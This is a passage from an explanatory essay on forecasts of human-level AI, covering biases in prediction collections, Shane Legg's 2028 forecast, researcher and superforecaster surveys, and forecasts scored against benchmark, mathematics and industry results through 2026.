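- two with a wait of twenty years
- one with a wait of thirty years

Although forecasters never changed their habits, the failed predictions have an average wait of under 17 years, compared with 20 for all nine. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter waits on average than the full set. If they don't, recent forecasters must be giving shorter waits than their predecessors did, rather than repeating them. Directly comparing predictions made before and after 2000 gives better evidence, and it suggests that habits changed little.

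Forecasters can be right to keep predicting the same wait. Suppose AI needs one more idea, and the idea has a 3.4% chance of being found each year, no matter how long people have looked. The chance that nobody finds it within twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or about one half, so the median wait is twenty years. If nobody has found it a decade later, the median wait is still twenty years. But a forecaster who believed that AI depended on faster computers should have shortened the predicted wait as computers improved.

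### Who gets into a collection

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions in AI Impacts' version by who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Eighteen came from a close-knit group of futurists who, from the 1990s, debated the technological singularity on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three groups make up 46 of the 65 predictions, or about 70%.

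Kruel interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and a historian. But most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI created, and Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, was a regular on Extropy Chat. The people searching for predictions therefore found many of them in their own circles. In his own reading, Muehlhauser came across several predictions that the collection lacked, and he thinks searchers with contacts in machine learning might have assembled a quite different set. Also, 18 opinions aren't independent when they come from friends who have argued about the same question for years.

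Predictions with early dates are more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and those who expect it later will probably leave it out, so anyone collecting predictions from the books will find only the early ones.

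Collectors can make this worse by leaving out skeptical answers. Kurzweil once bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original database listed Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's. It also included estimates of 70 years from a group whose members could apparently answer only "within 70 years", "much later" or "never". The other two answers were left out, and the 70-year figure came from the wording of the question. A newer collection, *2025 in AI predictions*, includes negative forecasts, such as Gary Marcus's expectation that domestic robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product".

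People usually agree to take a survey before they see the questions, so AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people to measure the effect of publication. The median prediction from AI researchers was 2062 in Kruel's interviews and 2051 in public statements. For AGI researchers, the interviews gave the earlier median, 2031 compared with 2033. The comparison is rough because the answers Kruel collected count in both sets. AI Impacts concludes that publication makes the median too early by less than a decade.

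Who becomes an expert may have a larger effect. Someone who thinks general intelligence is within reach has more reason to spend a career on it, so the field may attract people who were hopeful before they knew much about the subject. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates this effect at roughly two decades for AGI researchers, based on the gap between their predictions and those of other AI researchers. Surveys don't remove this bias, because most of them sample the same kinds of people.

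The two-decade figure is closer to an upper limit than a measurement, since AGI researchers might also have expected AI sooner because they understood it better. Adding twenty years to their median of 2033 would have given 2053, which is much later than the forecasts made in 2026 from computing power and test results. If those forecasts are right, the correction will have made the original estimate worse.

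### Shane Legg's 2028

In 2011, Kruel asked Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind in 2010, for the years by which human-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. At the end of that year he wrote that he was again leaving his prediction unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode (the single most likely year) of 2025. A log-normal distribution has a longer tail on the late side, which suits a project that can overrun by more than it can finish early.

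His two answers have about the same midpoint but very different ranges. If the distribution starts in 2011, a mean of 17 years and a mode of 14 imply a 10% chance by about 2021 and a 90% chance by about 2036, a range of 15 years. His interview answers span 32 years.

Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had formed the prediction more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predicted wait has therefore shrunk over time, from more than 25 years at first to 17 in 2011 and less since, rather than staying at twenty years. The prediction doesn't fit the Maes-Garreau law either, since Legg will be about 54 in 2028.

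The deadline for his nearer prediction has passed. In 2011 he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. The closest early match was probably DeepMind's Gato, which could caption pictures, chat, play video games and control a robot arm. It appeared in 2022, more than two years after his deadline, and didn't process sound.

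Legg's target has become more precise and may have become easier. In an interview quoted by The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, he defined AGI as a machine that can do "the sorts of cognitive things" people can do. He now separates two levels, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. "Minimal AGI" is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional work such as inventing a scientific theory, and he expects it three to six years later. His 2028 date is for minimal AGI. If he meant something closer to full AGI in 2011, his forecast has slipped by several years even though the date is still 2028.

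In September 2026 he still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and rejected claims that GPT-6 Astra was already AGI, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He thought Astra did not meet even OpenAI's definition.

Legg's consistency is weaker evidence about forecasters in general, because many people made forecasts around 2000, and someone who predicted 2010 would not be giving interviews about it now. His own forecast can at least be graded, because he has proposed a test for minimal AGI. A system must pass a broad set of ordinary human cognitive tasks, and then teams with full access to its workings must search for months without finding a weak point. A system finished in December 2027 therefore could not pass until well into 2028.

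## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Surveys have less publication bias than collections of predictions, because the organisers choose whom to ask and hear from researchers who rarely think about human-level AI. Most surveys of the past two decades have put the median date between 2035 and 2070. But the same group of researchers can give dates many decades apart when the wording of the question changes, so it is hard to say what they expect.

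### From 67 respondents to 2,778

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take to build a machine with the intelligence of an adult human. Of these, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 (the total is 101% because of rounding). The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022. Only the first group was as hopeful as Simon had been in 1960. The most cautious answer was also the most common, and it was right, because no machine had reached human level by 2022. If Chen and colleagues are right that language models have reached it since, people who said 50 years were only a few years too early.

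AI Impacts has run the largest modern surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, which went to everyone the researchers could contact who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive in AI Impacts' demanding sense, which covers every task. They had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and say when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone used them for it.

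Each person gave three years and a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, used an easier target, which was machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The newest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the views of a standing panel that includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments).

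| Survey | Who answered | What machines must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Match adult human intelligence | Between 1992 and 2022 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Highly cited AI scientists | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 296 AI researchers | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
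| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts on its panel | Nearly all non-physical work, better than most professionals | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Superforecasters on its panel | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

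The forecast dates have little to do with how hard the target is. Zhang and colleagues asked about an easier target than AI Impacts did and got almost the same date. The 2026 panel left out physical work, yet its experts gave a later date than researchers in 2023 gave for AI that could do every task. The surveys asked different people, so the comparison is rough, but many respondents may have answered from a general sense of when "human-level" AI would arrive and paid little attention to the definition.

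Forecasts for human-level AI also move separately from forecasts for individual tasks. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers moved their forecast for an AI-written bestseller from 2059 to 2034. Their forecast for human-level AI hardly changed, going from 2058 to 2060 when Zhang and colleagues analysed both surveys in the same way. Among the 49 people who answered both surveys, the combined forecast for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, although a change that size could be chance in so small a group.

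Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task came forward by 13 years, but the dates for 32 narrower tasks came forward by only one year on average. The date for every task depends on the hardest one, which may not have been on the list, so it needn't move with the others. But nothing in the answers about particular tasks explains a jump of 13 years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and they may have changed researchers' general impression of the field more than their view of any one task. AI Impacts had also begun inviting researchers who had published in any of six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference.

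AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey. Its subtitle calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the expected dates moved earlier again.

### Who takes part

About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited in 2023 took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and those who replied may be unusual. To avoid attracting only people with strong opinions, the organisers described the subject in the invitation as "the future of AI progress" and paid people to respond. Only about a tenth of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The sample is therefore much less dominated by one circle of friends than the MIRI collection was.

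The organisers also looked up details of people who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the other respondents, so the survey would probably have given a slightly earlier date if everyone had replied.

The organisers' choice of population matters more. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults and found that 91% of the staff but only 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's staff know more about the technology than most people and use it more effectively, but they also chose to work at an AI company and stand to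 gain if it succeeds. Knowledge and enthusiasm could each explain the gap, as with the AGI researchers in the published collections.

### Every task or every occupation

In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,714 people the question about tasks. It asked another 774, chosen at random, when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. The gap makes little sense if both groups understood the questions in the same way, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

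The gap also appeared in 2016 and 2022, and Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have made full automation seem further away. The question about occupations also lacked the instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Some respondents may have thought more about physical work. Some may also have considered when employers would replace their staff, despite instructions not to.

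Their predictions about which jobs would be automated last now look poor, because the most common category was computing and mathematics, where AI has since made some of its most impressive advances.

A second change of wording also has a large effect. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take for an event to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable the event was within a given number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers before any curve-fitting.

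| Target | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within a longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

The median answer to nearly the same question ranges from a 50% chance within 20 years to a 10% chance within 50 years. For tasks, Grace and colleagues' curves reach 50% in 2040 when respondents supplied the years and in 2057 when they supplied the probabilities. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the published date of 2047 gives them equal weight. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019.

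Despite these differences, the surveys can still measure change, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that in 2016 the median answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 100 years. By 2023 it was 70 years. Researchers' expectations have clearly moved earlier on both questions, though neither gives a reliable date.

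### Combining the answers

Tom Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of one question. He pooled the 2023 answers to both with equal weight and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Nearly all of the shift in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073 comes from the pooling, because his other changes hardly affect that date for either question.

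One reason for pooling is that people quote the survey selectively. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited it and found seven that gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Readers of those six would not have known that the similar question about occupations produced an answer in the next century.

Adamczewski also combined the individual curves differently. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, while he took the median, or middle answer. Suppose five researchers put the chance of automation by 2050 at 0%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The average is 31%, although three of the five think it very unlikely, and the median is 5%. For a much later year, the same five might say 5%, 60%, 95%, 100% and 100%. The two lowest answers pull the average down to 72%, while the median is 95%. Taking the median therefore makes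 the group look more certain, both that automation won't come soon and that it will come eventually.

Averaging the years themselves would be much worse, because a few people entered enormous numbers. The average answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years. Adamczewski also replaced the type of curve that Grace and colleagues had used, because it often missed one of a respondent's three points badly, but this made almost no difference to the combined result.

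Adamczewski is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, but has very little confidence that the middle answer is better than the average. He advises against quoting the 50% date alone because it hides how much researchers disagree. The middle half of them gave full automation by 2048 a chance between 1% and 60%. For occupations in the later decades of this century, answers cluster near 0% and near 100%. A combined date of 2073 is a useful warning to people who quote only 2047, but it is a compromise between incompatible answers, and few researchers may hold it.

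### Hanson's question about the past

The economist Robin Hanson tried to avoid asking for dates at all. From about 2012, when he met experienced AI researchers, he asked how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. They typically said 5 to 10%, and they hadn't noticed progress speeding up. If progress continues at a steady rate, the whole distance takes:

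- 20 years ÷ 10% = 200 years
- 20 years ÷ 5% = 400 years

Hanson reasoned that researchers know the history of their own subfield much better than the future of AI as a whole. This is a sensible reason to ask them about their subfields, and the answers were a useful warning that researchers who gave dates around 2050 might not have compared them with their own experience. But his sample was small and informal, and the calculation depends on progress staying steady.

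In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 65% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and only 11% said it had been slower. An estimate of the percentage of the distance to human-level ability already covered is hard to interpret if progress compounds. An ability that stands at 5% of the human level and doubles every two years reaches 100% in less than nine years, even if it took decades to reach 5%.

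At 10% every twenty years, a subfield would have covered only another 7% of the distance to human level from 2012 to 2026. Progress in language, programming and mathematics has been far greater, so Hanson's estimate was much too slow for these subjects. It may be closer for physical skills, where machines still do much less of the work. A target that includes every kind of work could therefore take much longer to reach than recent progress in mathematics suggests, though Hanson's method doesn't show that it will take centuries.

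### The panel of spring 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI, which it defined as an AI system on general sale that meets two conditions:

- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour

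Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

News reports could easily leave out the condition that AGI arrives this century, but it changes the result. A 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under that condition, multiplied by an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, gives a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

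The panel is also predicting when most of its members will agree that AGI exists. People already disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, so that agreement might come some time after a system first meets the definition. If panellists gave the year they expect agreement, their dates are later than those they would give for the technology itself.

An earlier question had a more serious version of this problem. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description as the best match for the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that the two differ. For example, an expert who was certain that progress would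 be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The same critic complained that even the slow scenario was "extremely aggressive", which left people who expected less progress without a suitable answer.

According to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute accepted the first point and corrected its wording. The 2026 question about AGI is better because respondents give the probability that a majority will agree instead of choosing between three scenarios.

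The panel's views have changed slowly. In 2025 and 2026, members rated the effect AI would have on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts still disagree widely on specific questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

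The panel answered six months before that proof and before METR's report on faster research at Anthropic. In November, the AI Futures Project's forecasts put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65%. That capability is close to the panel's definition of AGI. The median expert had given AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming that it would arrive this century.

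## Forecasts scored against results

Nobody can yet grade most forecasts of AGI, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. Several contests and surveys have already asked about such milestones. Most of the forecasts they collected about test scores and mathematics put progress too late, one of them by decades, while many public predictions about jobs and products put it too early.

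### Go and the MATH test

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked when AI would beat the best players at the board game Go after training on no more games than a top human plays, perhaps 50,000 in a lifetime. The median forecast was about 2034. Writers sometimes cite this famous forecast as absurdly late, because DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol that March. That is partly a misunderstanding. AlphaGo had played millions of games against itself, so its victory doesn't settle whether the forecast was wrong.

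Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, began a forecasting contest in August 2021 that is much easier to grade. He recruited professional forecasters through Hypermind to predict the best score any AI would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had $5,000 in prizes. One test, MATH, contains mathematics competition problems without multiple-choice answers. Another, MMLU, contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

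The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the score in June 2022 was 50.3%. On MMLU the forecasters expected 57.1%, but the best model scored about 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely. Their forecasts were slightly too low on a video-recognition test and slightly too high on a test that uses pictures altered to fool the program.

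The MATH forecast looked worse through bad luck, because Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. Even if Google had published a day later, the 2025 forecast would have been too low, because AI had nearly reached it three years early. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a separate forecast, which put the chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026 at only about one in four.

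The second year went better for some forecasters. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found that his own forecasts from July 2022 had been close on MATH and MMLU. He ranked himself and the public forecasting site Metaculus joint first, followed by AI experts, superforecasters, and then the Hypermind forecasters. This ranking is based on only two tests, and he had to judge the experts and superforecasters partly by what Metaculus expected for 2024.

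AI has not always moved faster than forecasters expected. A comment on *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* cites an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus that found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. Steinhardt chose his four tests before anyone knew the results, so he didn't pick them for their surprising results, but four is a small sample.

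### The tournament of 2022

A larger comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI later achieved. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

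| Result | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated the pace of progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The size of the experts' advantage depends on the measure. They gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if we score it as a yes-or-no question, their Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The four errors also aren't independent, since underestimating language models would be enough to cause all of them.

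Some superforecasters also hadn't kept up with recent AI results. Steinhardt found that their first-round forecasts gave only a 5% chance that a model would score above 55% on the MATH benchmark by 2024, although Google's model had just scored 50.3%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

Despite these errors, superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and energy. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than assuming that trends would continue.

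The participants expected climate technology to advance much faster than it did, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the real price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

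### The 421 forecasters of 2025

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 who took part. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, most of them five years or less. Half expected HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, by 2030, which made the group far more confident of rapid progress than most researchers.

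| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
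| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was seven percentage points too high, and the Cybench forecast was twenty points too low. Epoch AI first described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but a later correction to the result doubled the error to nearly 13 points. The starting values include results from OpenAI's o3 model. The organisers updated some of these values several weeks after the survey opened, so early respondents may have worked from lower numbers.

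Outdated information also explains part of the error on revenue. The $4.7 billion included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year by December. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still much too low, because revenue grew nearly fivefold. But the forecasters greatly overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem.

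They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. They correctly thought its ratings for hacking and for AI acting on its own would probably rise from low to medium.

### Todd's review of 2026

Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. In October 2026 he scored his own predictions and other people's, including some from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. The time-horizon figures in the table come from the institute's report on a later round of that panel, and the rest come from Todd.

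| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro: competitive programming | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length AI completes 80% of the time | Median expert | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
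| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most of the panel's, but it was still more than three years too late. The AI Digest's readers had done much better several months earlier, when they predicted 40% by the end of 2025. Todd expected only 32% a year after that. The readers' general expectation of fast progress apparently helped more on this question than Todd's later information.

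Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his ranges, and in the other two he predicted much slower progress than occurred. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. He correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

The time-horizon forecast became outdated unusually fast. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best time horizon at 80% reliability was an hour and a half. By 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR had measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In the same panel, the median superforecaster expects AI to reach eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037, so superforecasters no longer expect the slowest progress on every question about AI.

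### Mathematics, thirty years early

The largest error among these forecasts was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Six were still open at the time of the survey, and AI had helped settle two of those by the end of November 2026.

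The researchers may have thought 2026 was possible even though their median was 2054. Someone who thought the chance was the same every year, and that the cumulative chance reached 50% after thirty years, would have given it about a 4.5% chance of happening within two years. Todd's own forecast was similar, at 7% by December 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance by 2040, counting problems that AI only substantially helped to solve. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted such progress. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

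The first of the two results concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI had an unreleased model start work on all six open problems. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Up to 10,000 copies of the model worked together for about 88 hours and produced a proof that a flow can break down. Verifying the proof took another 17 hours in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs that Alpöge also used for the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof an AI had found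 so far, if it survived further scrutiny.

The Clay institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI's model proved the two that allow a smooth outside force on the fluid. Either proof would count as an answer under the institute's terms, but many mathematicians consider the version without a force the real problem. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on that version, written with AI's help. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported the next day that the pair had not yet released a numerical calculation that the argument depends on.

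OpenAI's written proof is also disputed. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) shows that it doesn't correspond to the version in Lean. A computer can check only the Lean version, so a successful check is no evidence for a written argument that differs from it. The mismatch doesn't show that the Lean proof contains an error. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents never saw the pair's unpublished work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped improve its models. A strict grader might therefore hesitate to credit the AI with the whole discovery.

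The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a clearer case. Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had checked, so nobody had to translate the problem for this proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes using two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge's library proves exactly this statement. Several separate proof checkers then accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed his own checks and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Mathematicians are still working out how to explain the proof. Rubinstein's draft guide of 22 November runs to 265 pages and leaves thirteen steps without a proof in ordinary mathematical language.

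Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so the Riemann proof doesn't show AI choosing and solving a famous problem alone. The Navier–Stokes agents worked more independently, but on versions of the problem that many mathematicians find less interesting. If either result counts, the milestone was reached in 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before its median forecast. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

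### Forecasts that came too early

The best-known predictions about AI and work have a much worse record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Hinton was predicting what AI would be able to do, which a count of jobs doesn't measure directly. But no system could do all of a radiologist's work in 2021, so his date was too early by that measure too.

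Driverless cars are another example. In April 2019 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It had none at the end of 2020. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix that year, but took several more years to expand to other large cities.

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the eleven predictions on its list by September 2026, and four had missed. Besides Hinton's, they were:

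- Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025
- a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The one correct prediction, credited to Yudkowsky, was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did so with 35 points out of 42. But in 2021 Yudkowsky had said only that the chance was at least 16%, while Paul Christiano put it at 8%. Similarly, Altman had written only that the first agents "may" join the workforce. Recording such statements as plain predictions leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty. The Ledger also chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

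Todd judges company leaders much less harshly. He thinks they were the main group to expect progress too soon over the previous 18 months, but that they were only slightly off. His rule is that whatever they predict will happen in six months usually takes six to 18 months. By that standard, a six-month prediction that comes true after a year is fairly good, but it would count as a miss in the Ledger.

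The delay may matter more for long forecasts than for short ones. Todd's rule is that events take one to three times as long as leaders say, which would turn Hassabis's estimate of two to three years for AGI into two to nine. But the rule describes recent predictions about near-term progress, and nobody knows whether it holds for AGI. Musk's date for AGI has passed, but most of the other leaders' dates have not.

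### The measured pace of AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI progress month by month, so people can compare it with events before its main predictions come due. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. After 16 months, they had reached roughly the point that the scenario reached after 11 to 14. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts, although many people had thought it extreme.

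The scenario even underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, putting it at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd also notes that the scenario followed the course its writers thought most likely, not their median forecast, which was slower. However, the project graded its own work, and an average pace is weak evidence about the later part of the scenario, in which AI takes over AI research.

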